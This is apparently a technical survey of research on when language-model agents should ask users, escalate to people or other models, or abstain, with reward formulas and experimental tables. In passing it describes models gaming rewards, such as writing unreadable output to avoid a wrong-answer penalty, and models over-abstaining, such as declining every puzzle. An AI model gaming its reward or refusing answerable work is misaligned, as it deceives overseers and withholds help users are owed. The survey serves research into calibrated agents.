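Because most queries are clear, asking on 26% of them leads to many needless questions. With 16% of queries ambiguous, the agent asks needlessly on about 22% of all queries and usefully on about 14%, so roughly three in five of the queries on which it asks are clear. When Li and colleagues applied the same method to Gemma-2-9B, it asked on only 3% of clear queries, and these made up about one in six of the queries on which it asked. They ran each configuration once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

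When the model in training, rather than a frozen reference model, scored its questions, it asked the user about only 23% of ambiguous queries and its answer score fell to 0.61.

### Separating whether to ask from what to ask

AskBench and CIGAsk each train one model to decide whether to ask and to write the question. *Clarify or Answer* (Cao, Wen and Wang, 2026) separates these tasks for questions about images. For example, an agent might need to know where a photograph was taken to tell whether it was taken in the first or second half of the year.

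A controller learns from labelled examples whether to ask the user a question. The examples are drawn from 266 image questions that lack context and 266 that have enough. A separate model, trained with GRPO on only the ambiguous examples, writes the question. Because the controller decides whether to ask, training the second model on ambiguous examples alone doesn't make the system ask more often.

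The question writer earns points for a short, well-formed question that targets the missing context, differs from the original question and resembles one that a person approved. It earns another 0.5 if the reply changes the final answer, even if the change is from right to wrong. CIGAsk avoids this problem by measuring support for the right answer. Cao and colleagues report higher accuracy with three models on three datasets, with most of the gain coming from a single question. Their own dataset leaves only about 80 examples for testing.

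*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) bases its reward only on the format of the agent's response and a judge's rating of its question. The agent's success rate on simulated booking tasks still rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, and conversations did not get longer. However, the reward includes no penalty for asking, so the agent has no direct reason to avoid an unnecessary question.

### Asking the right number of questions

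An agent may need several replies from the user before it can answer. Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, built a test in which they could calculate the ideal number of questions. A shopper refers to an item, such as "that jacket", and the agent has a list of items the shopper could mean. It can ask up to three questions about details such as brand, price or position before choosing one. A right choice earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 (λ = 1), and each question deducts 0.1. A question is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance of being right by more than 5 percentage points.

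A program that knows the intended item finds the ideal number of questions by asking about whichever detail best narrows the list, until one item remains. Of the 2,483 test cases, 69% need no question, 22% need one and 9% need two or more. Khebour and Krishnaswamy compared several policies built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The last two columns give the share of cases in which the agent asked exactly the ideal number.

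| Policy | Right choices | Questions per case | Average reward | Two needed | Three or more needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 79.2% | 0 | 0.584 | 0% | 0% |
| No instructions about asking | 78.2% | 0.79 | 0.486 | 5% | 6% |
| Always ask once | 89.2% | 1.00 | 0.684 | 0% | 0% |
| Imitate the ideal policy | 99.0% | 0.43 | 0.938 | 89% | 67% |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 98.3% | 0.39 | 0.926 | 70% | 35% |
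| Imitation, then a trained chooser (BACE) | 99.2% | 0.43 | 0.940 | 85% | 83% |

Without instructions about asking, the model asked many questions, but few were useful. Most were offers to do something else, such as adding an item to the shopper's cart. Always asking once scored higher than never asking, but only because the penalty for each question was small. With a penalty of 0.2 points per question, the two policies would score the same.

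GRPO made the model more likely to stop too soon. In one of five runs, the model gradually stopped asking second questions, and by the end it answered after one question in 84% of the cases that needed more. The average reward in that run was still 0.881, because few cases needed a second question. An assessor should therefore report results separately by the number of questions needed. Stopping one question short greatly reduces the expected reward in each case it affects. With two equally likely items left, guessing earns 0 on average, while asking one more question that settles the choice earns 0.9.

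In BACE, a frozen model writes one possible question and one possible answer, and a small trained component chooses between them. It keeps track of which items the replies have ruled out. In over 99% of decisions, it asked a question when more than one item remained and answered otherwise. A designer could program that rule directly wherever the agent has a complete list of possibilities, but most agents don't have one. The test also makes it especially easy to decide whether to ask at all, since an unambiguous case lists only one item.

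### When the user's attention is limited

An agent can sometimes find a missing detail without asking the user. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) calculate how many searches should fail before the agent asks. In their model, the agent can search records that may contain the detail, such as past orders, or ask a person who is available only some of the time. After asking, it can keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

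In their example, there is a 60% chance that the records contain the detail, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if they do. The first search therefore succeeds 30% of the time. After one failure the next search has a 21% chance of success, after three it has 8%, and after five it has 2%. Each search costs 0.1, each period of delay costs 1, and the person's time to answer costs 1. The person is available in half of the periods. The best time to ask then depends on the fee for interrupting them:

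| Fee for interrupting | Failed searches before asking |
|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 |
| 60 | 6 |

After asking, the agent should search while the person is busy, as long as the expected saving exceeds the 0.1 penalty for a search. A successful search saves 1 for the person's time and 2 for an average wait of two periods, or 3 in total. Searching is therefore worthwhile while its chance of success is above 0.1/3, or 3.3%, so the agent should stop after five failures. If the person were available in only one period in ten, a successful search would save 11, and the agent should stop after seven.

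An agent may also have reason to ask sooner when the person is less available. In a simpler case, one search settles whether the records contain the detail, and the penalty for interrupting is 1. By Wang and colleagues' formula, the agent should then search first only if the chance that the records contain the detail is above a threshold, which is 37% if the person is always available, 42% if they are available half the time and 46% if they are available a quarter of the time. If the person is busy, the agent can search while it waits and may be able to withdraw the question before it takes up their time.

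The agent also has more reason to ask sooner if it has other work it can do while it waits. If the person is available half the time, one period of remaining work raises the 42% figure to 52.5%.

When several agents share one person, each question can delay the others. Wang and colleagues simulated 864 cases with three or four tasks each. Asking whenever possible cost 31% more than the best policy on average, and 60% more when the person was available a quarter of the time. Searching once and then asking cost 43% more. A policy that considered each task separately cost only 1.2% more on average, but up to 21% more in the worst case. The researchers' policy, which estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other, came within 0.07% of the best on average.

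They also tested the policies with language-model agents that chose suppliers. When the person's time was scarce and searching was expensive, their policy cost an average of 11% less than considering each task separately. The saving varied widely across the ten groups of tasks, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues assume that an agent never acts on a guess, which amounts to a very high penalty λ. With a lower penalty, an agent whose searches have failed may do better to answer based on the most likely interpretation than to interrupt the user.

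### Impatient users and wrong replies

The simulated users in these experiments always replied when the agent asked a question, but real users may leave. If 10% of them leave after a question, and an abandoned conversation scores 0, asking in the shipyard example loses another 0.09 points on average at λ = 1. That is nearly as much as the full penalty for a question in Khebour and Krishnaswamy's test. If 10% leave after each question, an agent that asks three questions loses 27% of its users before it answers.

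Users can also misunderstand the question or reply carelessly. If 20% of replies point to the wrong closure and the agent believes them, its chance of being right after asking falls from 95% to 76%. Asking is then worth at most 0.19 points at λ = 1, a third of its value with a reliable user.

Li and colleagues found a similar effect when they replaced GPT-4o with a 3-billion-parameter model as the simulated user. The agent asked the user about 46% of ambiguous queries instead of 87%, and its score after asking fell from 0.77 to 0.54. In eight conversations they checked by hand, the small model's reply matched the user's intended meaning only once. A 7-billion-parameter model's reply matched it in all eight, and the agent did almost as well with it as with GPT-4o.

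A designer who has records of real conversations can measure how often people leave or reply unhelpfully after a question, and make the simulated user do so at the same rates. The reward's penalty for asking a question should then reflect only the time and effort of replying, since the simulation already accounts for users who leave.

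## When to hand over to a person or another model

An agent that asks the user for a missing detail still has to answer afterwards, whereas one that escalates leaves the answer to a person or a stronger model. The value of escalating therefore depends on how often that helper is right.

Let h be the helper's chance of being right and k the cost of the helper's time in points. Answering earns (1 + λ)q − λ on average, and escalating earns (1 + λ)h − λ − k. The agent should answer the question itself only when

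q > h − k/(1 + λ).

Suppose the helper is right 95% of the time and costs 0.5 points.

| Penalty λ | Value of escalating | Answer when q is above | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 45% | Escalate |
| 1 | 0.40 | 70% | Escalate |
| 4 | 0.25 | 85% | Escalate |
| 9 | 0.00 | 90% | Escalate or abstain |
| 19 | −0.50 | 95% | Abstain |

As λ grows, k/(1 + λ) shrinks, so the confidence an agent needs to answer rather than escalate rises towards the helper's accuracy, 95%. An agent that is 96% sure should not hand its question to this helper, however large the penalty.

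Escalating is better than abstaining only when λ is below (h − k)/(1 − h), which is 0.45/0.05 = 9 in this example. Above that, the helper's errors lose too many points, and the agent should answer or abstain according to the usual threshold of λ/(1 + λ). A helper who can also say "I don't know" stays useful at higher penalties. If they are right on 90% of questions, wrong on 2% and decline the rest, escalating earns 0.9 − 0.02λ − 0.5, which is positive when λ is below 20.

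An agent should be more confident before answering if it can hand the question to a good helper. Suppose the billing company's agent can pass a question to a member of staff who is right 98% of the time and whose time costs £6, or 0.4 points. At the company's λ of 2.3, the agent should answer only when it is more than 86% sure, compared with 70% when its only alternative was to abstain.

### Free helpers and overloaded ones

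If the reward deducts nothing for the helper's time, the bar equals h. An agent whose chances of being right are spread evenly from 0 to 100% would then send 95% of its questions to the 95%-accurate helper above, even when the helper raises the chance of a right answer only from 94% to 95%. At λ = 1, deducting 0.1 points for each handover lowers that share to 90%, and deducting 0.5 lowers it to 70%. Some rewards count every escalation as a success, which is equivalent to setting h to 1 and k to 0, so the agent gains nothing by answering.

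A charge for escalating that suits a single question can overload the reviewers when there are many. With 1,000 questions a day, λ = 1 and k = 0.5, the agent escalates 700. If the reviewers hurry and their accuracy falls to 85%, the bar for answering should drop from 70% to 60%, and the agent should answer the 100 questions on which it is 60% to 70% sure. If the reviewers can handle only 600 questions properly, the designer can raise k to 0.7, which also lowers the bar to 60% but keeps the reviewers' accuracy at 95%. The right charge therefore depends on the length of the queue as well as on a reviewer's wages. Wang, Liu and Wang's simulations of several agents sharing one person showed the same dependence.

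### Whether models follow stated costs

In *Act or Escalate*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) measured when eight language models act on their own predictions and when they escalate to a person. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment as toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate more highly. Each case included the accuracy of a simple prediction rule in similar cases. The model made its prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate.

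In their cost scheme, a right action costs nothing, a wrong one costs c_w and an escalation costs c_l. They assume that the person is always right, so the agent should act when its chance of being right is above

1 − c_l/c_w.

This is the formula above with h = 1. If an error is four times as bad as an escalation, the threshold is 75%. If the person is right 95% of the time, it falls to 70%.

The researchers first told the models nothing about costs and estimated the accuracy at which each model escalated half of its cases. This implicit threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 56% for Qwen3.5-9B, 81% for a much larger Qwen3.5 model and 91% for GPT-5-nano. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B it was above 100%, because the fitted escalation rate stayed above one half even at perfect accuracy. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold. Replacing one model with another may therefore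 greatly change how many cases reach the reviewers, even with the same prompt.

They then told two of the models that a wrong action is four times as bad as escalating. The table shows how often their decisions matched the 75% rule, with and without extended reasoning, in which the model works through the problem at length before deciding.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs stated | 62.0% | 64.7% |
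| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Extended reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and extended reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

For Qwen3.5-9B, the cost statement had almost no effect without extended reasoning. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju explain that the costs give a model a reason to escalate, but it needs extended reasoning to work out what they imply. Extended reasoning without the cost statement made Qwen's predictions more accurate but made it escalate less. GPT-5-mini did respond to the costs at its lowest reasoning setting, possibly because OpenAI does not let users turn its reasoning off completely. The runs with extended reasoning used 50 cases per condition instead of 250, so their figures are less precise.

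Fine-tuning on worked decisions had a much larger effect. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B to read the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. With an accuracy of 80% and a ratio of 4, the product is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, which is below 1, so the model should act. After training, 98% to 100% of its decisions matched the rule on all four tasks, including the film task, which was left out of training.

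The trained model still could not judge its own accuracy. When the researchers removed the accuracy statement from the prompt, the model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and used it in the arithmetic. On the two tasks tested this way, about 84% of its decisions matched the rule across all cost ratios, but only 48% to 68% did at a ratio of 4, where the decision depends most on the exact figure. Untrained models also misjudge their accuracy in ways that no single correction can fix. GPT-5-mini's implied estimate of its accuracy averaged 80%, close to the true 78%, but it was up to 38 points too low in some loan cases and up to 27 points too high in some toxicity cases.

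### Using a separate program to decide

An operator can use a program that predicts the model's errors to decide when to hand over a case. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, built one for content moderation, where a language model labels posts and videos and people review the doubtful ones. Their program is a simple statistical model trained on cases with known labels. Its inputs are the language model's probability for each possible label, the language model's stated confidence, and whether its output marked the evidence or the moderation policy as unclear. If the predicted chance that the label is right falls below a set level, the case goes to a reviewer.

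Bachar and colleagues chose that level by minimising

c_mis × (errors missed) + (c_rev − c_mis) × (errors caught) + c_rev × (right labels reviewed),

where c_mis is the cost of an error that reaches the public and c_rev is the cost of a review. They estimated c_rev at 0.64 times c_mis. On a set of text posts labelled by GPT-4o-mini, they report a cost of $38 for their program, $132 for the best simple measure of confidence and $127 for trusting every label.

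The formula understates the cost of escalating because it counts the saving from each caught error twice. A caught error no longer incurs c_mis, but the formula also subtracts c_mis. The published figures imply that the program sent 148 cases to reviewers and caught about 100 of the 150 errors. The reviews and the missed errors together cost about $123, which is $4 less than trusting every label. For the other six models tested on these posts, the same calculation gives about $128 or more, so escalating saved nothing.

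The double counting also affects the choice of threshold. With a reviewer who is always right, the threshold should be 1 − 0.64, or 36%, but the published formula sets it at 68%, so too many cases go to review. At these costs, reviewing is worthwhile only if at least 64% of the reviewed labels are wrong. About 68% of the cases the program escalated were wrong, compared with 31% for the best simple measure, which needed 331 reviews to catch about 103 errors. The program is much better at finding errors, but the gain from review is small because 68% is only slightly above the break-even rate.

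### Handing over partway through an answer

A small model can also hand over to a larger one before it has finished its own answer, which saves the computing it would have spent on a failed attempt. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives a rule for this. In the notation used here, the small model should escalate when

q < h − k/L + R/L,

where L is the cost of a wrong answer compared with a right one (1 + λ in points) and R is the cost of the computing it still needs to finish. The last term makes escalating more attractive early on, when most of the answer remains to be written.

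Like Davidov and colleagues' stopping rule, this one can act too soon because it ignores the value of waiting. In a simulation, answers took 40 steps with a penalty of 0.002 per step, h = 0.9, k = 0.15 and L = 1. The bar started at 83%, above the small model's average success rate of 60%, so the model handed over 62% of questions at the first step. A rule that included the value of waiting kept the bar between 2% and 8% until the last step, when it rose to 75%. This reduced the total share of questions handed over from 68% to 40% and raised the share of right answers from 93.4% to 96.0%.

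Shaikh also tested a simpler rule, with a fixed threshold, on 257 short programming tasks. The small model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 62% of them alone, and the 7-billion-parameter version solved 81%. A separate predictor estimated the small model's chance of success from the probabilities of the words it had written, and the larger model took over if the estimate fell below 50%. This happened on 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through the small model's answer, and the pair solved 75% of all tasks. The pair generated about as many tokens as the small model working alone, whereas a system that always let the small model finish first generated 41% more. Token counts understate the computing that handovers require, because each token from the larger model takes several times as much computing.

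Any such rule fails when the small model is confidently wrong. In the simulation, Shaikh made 30% of the failing answers look like successful ones. Accuracy fell from 95% to 86%, and escalations fell from 47% to 37%.

### Helpers that fail on the same questions

A helper's average accuracy can be a poor guide to its accuracy on the questions it receives. In the programming test, the larger model solved 96% of the tasks the small model had solved, but only 54 (56%) of the 97 tasks the small model had failed. A helper that was right on 81% of tasks regardless of difficulty would have solved about 78 of those 97.

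The difference can change whether the agent should escalate. Suppose λ is 1, using the larger model deducts 0.5 points and the small model has a 20% chance of success. If h is 81%, escalating earns 0.12 points on average, slightly more than abstaining. But if the larger model succeeds on 96% of the tasks the small one can solve and 56% of the rest, h is 0.2 × 0.96 + 0.8 × 0.56, or 64%. Escalating then loses 0.22 points on average, so the agent should abstain.

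A helper model from another company may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different providers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend after adjusting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers may overstate how varied a group of models is.

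Forecasting gives weaker evidence. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered 568 yes-or-no questions, and their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Some of this correlation would occur even among excellent forecasters, since an event nobody could foresee makes them all wrong in the same direction.

A designer can have the helper answer a sample of the questions the agent escalates, and use the success rate on that sample as h instead of the average.

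### Passing questions down a chain of models

An agent's abstention can be the signal to try another model. Mohamadi and colleagues built chains from models trained with the same reward but different wrong-answer penalties (λ). A question goes first to the most cautious model, trained with λ = 10. If that model outputs "I don't know", the question passes to the models trained with penalties of 5, 2, 1 and 0 in turn, and the chain returns the first answer it gets.

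They tried this on logic puzzles in which the solver must work out who always tells the truth and who always lies. The chain got 88.1% of the puzzles right and 11.5% wrong, using 2.2 queries per puzzle on average. The model trained with no penalty got about 84% right on its own.

Their results on competition mathematics show what each model adds to the chain. The last column gives the number of extra right answers for each extra error.

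| Penalties of the models in the chain | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Queries per problem | Right answers gained per added error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 1.00 | – |
| 10, 5 | 82.6% | 5.4% | 12.0% | 1.34 | 7.5 |
| 10, 5, 2 | 86.7% | 6.2% | 7.1% | 1.46 | 4.7 |
| 10, 5, 2, 1 | 88.5% | 6.9% | 4.6% | 1.53 | 2.9 |
| 10, 5, 2, 1, 0 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0.1% | 1.58 | 0.5 |

If extra queries cost nothing, adding a model is worthwhile when the figure in the last column exceeds the operator's λ. An operator with λ = 4 should stop after the third model and let the chain abstain. The final model, which almost never abstains, is worth adding only when λ is below about 0.5.

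A chain may not do much better than one well-chosen model. With one query per problem, the model trained with λ = 1 got 87.6% of the mathematics problems right and 6.3% wrong, close to the results of the four-model chain. All the models in the chain started from the same base model, so they differ mainly in how readily they answer. Asking the model trained with no penalty 16 times and taking the most common answer got 91.1% right, slightly more than the full chain, but used ten times as many queries.

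### Asking the same model again

Asking the same model again can also turn an abstention into a right answer. The model chooses its words partly at random, so a second attempt may follow a different line of reasoning. Retrying suits puzzles, where the model has all the information it needs and may simply have given up. Of 44 abstentions that Mohamadi and colleagues examined, 59% cited time or effort, as in "This is taking too long". Retrying seems less likely to help when the agent lacks a fact, because another attempt brings no new evidence.

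With up to 64 attempts per puzzle, the model trained with λ = 1 raised its share of right answers from 77.5% to 92.5%. Its abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, and its wrong answers rose from 3% to 7%. About 79% of the added answers were right, compared with 96% of those it gave on the first attempt, so the extra attempts raise the score only when λ is below 3.75, even without counting the compute they use.

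Repeated asking weakens the caution the penalty produced, because the system keeps the first answer it gets and ignores earlier abstentions. If a model abstains on 90% of its attempts at a question, the chance that it abstains 64 times in a row is about 0.1%. An operator who wants to keep the original threshold should limit the number of attempts or count the abstentions as evidence against the eventual answer.

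## Training with a fixed penalty

A designer who trains with a fixed penalty chooses λ once and deducts it for every wrong answer throughout training. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Estimate how often the starting model answers each training question correctly.
2. Warm the model up on examples.
3. Permit abstention in the prompt.
4. Have the model attempt each question several times.
5. Score the attempts.
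6. Update the model.
7. Log right answers, wrong answers, abstentions and malformed outputs separately.

### Preparing the questions and the model

The starting model's success rates show which questions a planned λ would make it abstain on. For a success rate near 50%, an estimate from 16 attempts at a question has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, and 256 attempts reduce that to about 3. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sampled 256 answers to each question and treated the question as beyond the model's knowledge if all of them were wrong. A model with a 1% success rate on a question would fail all 256 attempts only 8% of the time, but it would fail all of eight attempts 92% of the time.

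Success rates also help in choosing training questions. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) dropped the questions their search agent always or never got right, because the model learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same reward. This reasoning applies when only right answers earn points. If abstaining scores better than a wrong answer, a question the model never gets right is a clear example of when to abstain, so there is good reason to keep some of these questions.

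Warm-up is a short stage of training before the penalty applies. It can teach the output format, the task or the habit of abstaining. Mohamadi and colleagues used it to teach the format before training Qwen3-1.7B on medical multiple-choice questions. In 30 steps, the share of correctly formatted responses rose from 58% to 98% and accuracy rose from 33% to 48%, mostly because the model stopped running out of space. Without this stage, about four in ten responses would have lost points for formatting alone.

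For harder tasks, the model may need worked examples from a stronger one. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their agent on 5,000 successful searches by GPT-oss-120b, a larger open model. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 3,000 worked solutions from OpenAI's o1 to prepare small models for questions about dates. They found that reinforcement learning failed without these solutions.

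A model that almost never abstains may also need examples of abstention, since training can only reinforce what the model already does occasionally. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) fixes λ at 1 and varies the points for abstaining. In its experiments, IBM's Granite-3.3-2B abstained on only 0.03% of competition mathematics problems when the prompt allowed it. At that rate, eight attempts at each of 8,000 problems would contain about 19 abstentions. After reinforcement learning, the model never abstained and got 66% of the problems right and 34% wrong.

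Jha and colleagues then added a warm-up in which they replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". The resulting model got 35% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 39%. λ must be above about 3.9 for this to be an improvement over always answering. Random replacement teaches the model to abstain, but not which questions to abstain on. When they instead replaced only the answers the model had got wrong, the final model got 21% right and 34% wrong. This should have worked better than random replacement, but it made "I don't know" the response to about 60% of the examples. They suggest limiting abstentions to 20–30% of the warm-up examples.

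The prompt should give the model a fixed phrase for abstaining that a program can recognise. It can also state the scoring rule, as Mohamadi and colleagues did for mathematics and medicine. Before penalty training, however, their medical model abstained about as often when the prompt gave a penalty of 1 (6.6% of questions) as when it gave a penalty of 5 (5.9%), so stating the rule was not enough by itself. Other wording can conflict with the reward. Jha and colleagues told their models to answer only if certain, although the rewards in one of their mathematics runs favoured answering whenever the chance of being right was above 2.5%. For logic puzzles, Mohamadi and colleagues told the model to say "I don't know" if it could not finish within 4,000 tokens, which may explain why so many of its abstentions cited a lack of time.

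### Scoring and updating

Zhou et al. generated 4 attempts per question, Mohamadi et al. and Jha et al. each generated 8, and Zhang et al. generated 16. A larger group of attempts takes more computing but is more likely to include a rare response. If a model abstains on 1% of its attempts, 4% of groups of 4 contain an abstention, compared with 8% of groups of 8 and 15% of groups of 16.

Malformed outputs need a lower score than wrong answers, or the model can avoid the penalty for a wrong answer by writing something the checker cannot read. In the puzzle and medical experiments, Mohamadi and colleagues deducted λ for a wrong answer and 1.5λ for a malformed output. Scaling both deductions with λ keeps the gap between them large at high penalties. At λ = 20, a wrong answer scores −20 and a malformed output −30. With a fixed extra deduction of half a point, the malformed output would have scored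 −20.5. At λ = 0 both deductions are zero, so malformed outputs need a separate penalty.

The checker matters as much as the penalty. When Wei and colleagues replaced their model judge with a simple rule-based checker, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and got none right. A strict rule rejects correct answers that are worded unexpectedly. Even in mathematics, Mohamadi and colleagues found that 10% to 21% of their models' apparent errors differed from the reference only in notation, such as a fraction typed differently.

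The update compares attempts at the same question. Suppose λ is 1 and eight attempts produce two right answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions. The mean reward is (2 − 4)/8 = −0.25, so the abstentions, at 0, score above the mean and become more probable. With four right answers and two wrong ones, the mean is +0.25 and the abstentions become less probable. In general, the update discourages abstention when more than λ/(1 + λ) of the answers in the group are right, so it applies the answering threshold to the success rate it observes. (Wei and colleagues write that a single right answer in the group is enough to discourage abstention, but with these rewards the right answers must outnumber the wrong ones.)

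Mohamadi and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a larger λ produces larger updates. They trained their puzzle models without a KL anchor. Zhang and colleagues also left out the anchor and used a separate control to keep the agent's outputs varied. Zhou and colleagues kept a weak anchor.

### What to log

A single average reward can hide what the model is learning. In Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle experiment with λ = 10, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% around step 80 and fell back to 10% by step 300, while abstention on hard puzzles stayed above 95%. A designer who stopped training at step 80 would have kept a model that abstained on almost every puzzle. Logging results for easy and hard questions separately would show the recovery on easy puzzles as it happened.

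Separate counts also show whether a fall in errors comes from better judgment. On competition mathematics, the same researchers counted malformed outputs as wrong, and errors fell from 11.4% at λ = 0 to 6.3% at λ = 1. Malformed outputs made up 1.6 points of the errors at λ = 0 and 0.2 points at λ = 1, so about a quarter of the improvement came from better formatting.

### One model trained under two rewards

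Wei and colleagues made the comparison missing from Kalai and colleagues' papers. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents in the prompt. One reward gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. Another gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which is the basic scheme with λ = 1. They also tried adding a reward of +1 for abstaining on questions that the starting model had got wrong in all 256 attempts.

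| Training reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| +1 right, −1 anything else | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| The same, with payment for abstaining on unknown questions | 58.0% | 30.6% | 11.4% |
| +1 right, 0 abstention, −1 wrong | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| The same, with payment for abstaining on unknown questions | 54.6% | 21.9% | 23.5% |

The right-or-wrong reward almost eliminated abstention. The three-valued reward led to 20.1 fewer errors per hundred questions, but also 3.7 fewer right answers. On hard questions that almost none of the methods could answer, the model trained with the three-valued reward abstained on 84.5% and got the rest wrong, while the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward got nearly all of them wrong.

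The model's caution carried over imperfectly to other datasets. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it abstained on only 2.7% and got 84.6% right, slightly more than before training. On MuSiQue, whose questions combine several facts, it got 15.0% right and 15.9% wrong, so at λ = 1 it would have scored slightly better by never answering. The method also helped larger models, but by less. Qwen2.5-32B's error rate on CRAG fell from 27.1% to 18.2%.

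### Raising the penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues call their method Reinforced Hesitation. They first trained Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, using a separate copy of the model for each penalty λ of 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20. Without a penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties from 1 to 5, errors fell to about 3% or less, and the models abstained on 5–10% of easy puzzles but 60–95% of hard ones. At λ = 10, more than 99% of the answers the model gave were right.

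The model trained at λ = 20 abstained on every puzzle. At that penalty, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being correct is above 95%. Results from the model trained at λ = 10 show that many puzzles were above this threshold. With a penalty of 20, that model would average 0.559 points per puzzle, compared with 0 for a model that never answers.

On the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, they trained Qwen3.5-4B on 3,994 problems and tested it on 2,538.

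| λ | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

The first increase in the penalty gives by far the best trade-off, preventing about six errors for each right answer lost. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 loses more than seven right answers for each error prevented. The researchers used the same problems to choose which version of each model to keep and to report the results, so the figures may be slightly too favorable.

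One test of whether the abstentions were well chosen is how the model trained without a penalty did on the problems that the others usually declined. It was right on 88.5% of all problems, but on only 34% of those the λ = 1 model declined and 75% of those the λ = 10 model declined. The last two figures are below the respective thresholds of 50% and 91%, so declining these problems as a whole was better than letting the model without a penalty answer them.

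A third experiment used questions from Indian medical entrance exams (MedMCQA), which test knowledge more than reasoning. Without a penalty, Qwen3-1.7B got only 50% of them right. It answered 54% of the questions at λ = 1, only 7% at λ = 5, and almost none at λ = 10. At λ = 5, 87% of the answers it gave were correct. The models behaved similarly on a different exam with longer questions about patients, so their caution did not depend on the format of the training questions.

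### Basing the reward on each question's difficulty

A fixed reward for abstaining treats easy and hard questions alike. Zhang and colleagues' method, AWA-RL (abstention-aware reinforcement learning), pays a search agent more for abstaining on questions it has usually failed. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Before training with abstention, they estimate the chance p that a version of the agent that never abstains will answer each question correctly, and raise any estimate below 5% to 5%. The reward for abstaining then starts at

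1 − p^γ,

where γ, the "courage" setting, lies between 0 and 1. Lower values make abstaining less attractive.

| Earlier success rate p | γ = 1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Because errors carry no penalty, an agent should answer when its chance of being correct exceeds the reward for abstaining. If its success rate p has not changed since it was estimated, it should answer when p is above 1 − p^γ. This means p must be above 50% for γ = 1, 38% for γ = 0.5 and 25% for γ = 0.2.

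Once a search has succeeded, the difficulty of the question is a poor guide to whether the agent should abstain. Suppose the agent has usually failed a question, so p is 5%, but this time it finds the deciding passage and is 90% sure of its answer. At γ = 1 it earns 0.95 by abstaining and 0.9 on average by answering, so the reward favours discarding a grounded answer. At γ = 0.2 abstaining earns 0.45, so the agent should answer.

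A second adjustment keeps the overall abstention rate near a target, the average of 1 − p^γ over the batch of questions. The reward for abstaining falls when the agent abstains more than the target, reaching −1 if it abstains every time, and rises towards 1 when it abstains less. With a target of 20% and a starting reward of 0.2, for example, the reward drops to −0.4 when the agent abstains on 60% of attempts and rises to 0.6 when it abstains on 10%. To prevent sudden swings, the researchers average the excess over successive steps and round it. In effect, γ sets how often the agent abstains, and the implied penalty for an error varies to match.

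The training also rewards the agent for citing evidence. A model judge scores whether the cited documents contain every fact needed for the answer, and deducts points for irrelevant citations. The update weights citation coverage at 3, the answer or abstention at 2, and irrelevant citations at −1.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,000 questions that require several facts from Wikipedia. These are the results after warm-up, averaged over three question sets:

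| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 46.9% | 19.3% | 33.8% |
| Fixed at 0.6 | 43.8% | 14.1% | 42.1% |
| Fixed at 0.8 | 42.6% | 13.3% | 44.1% |
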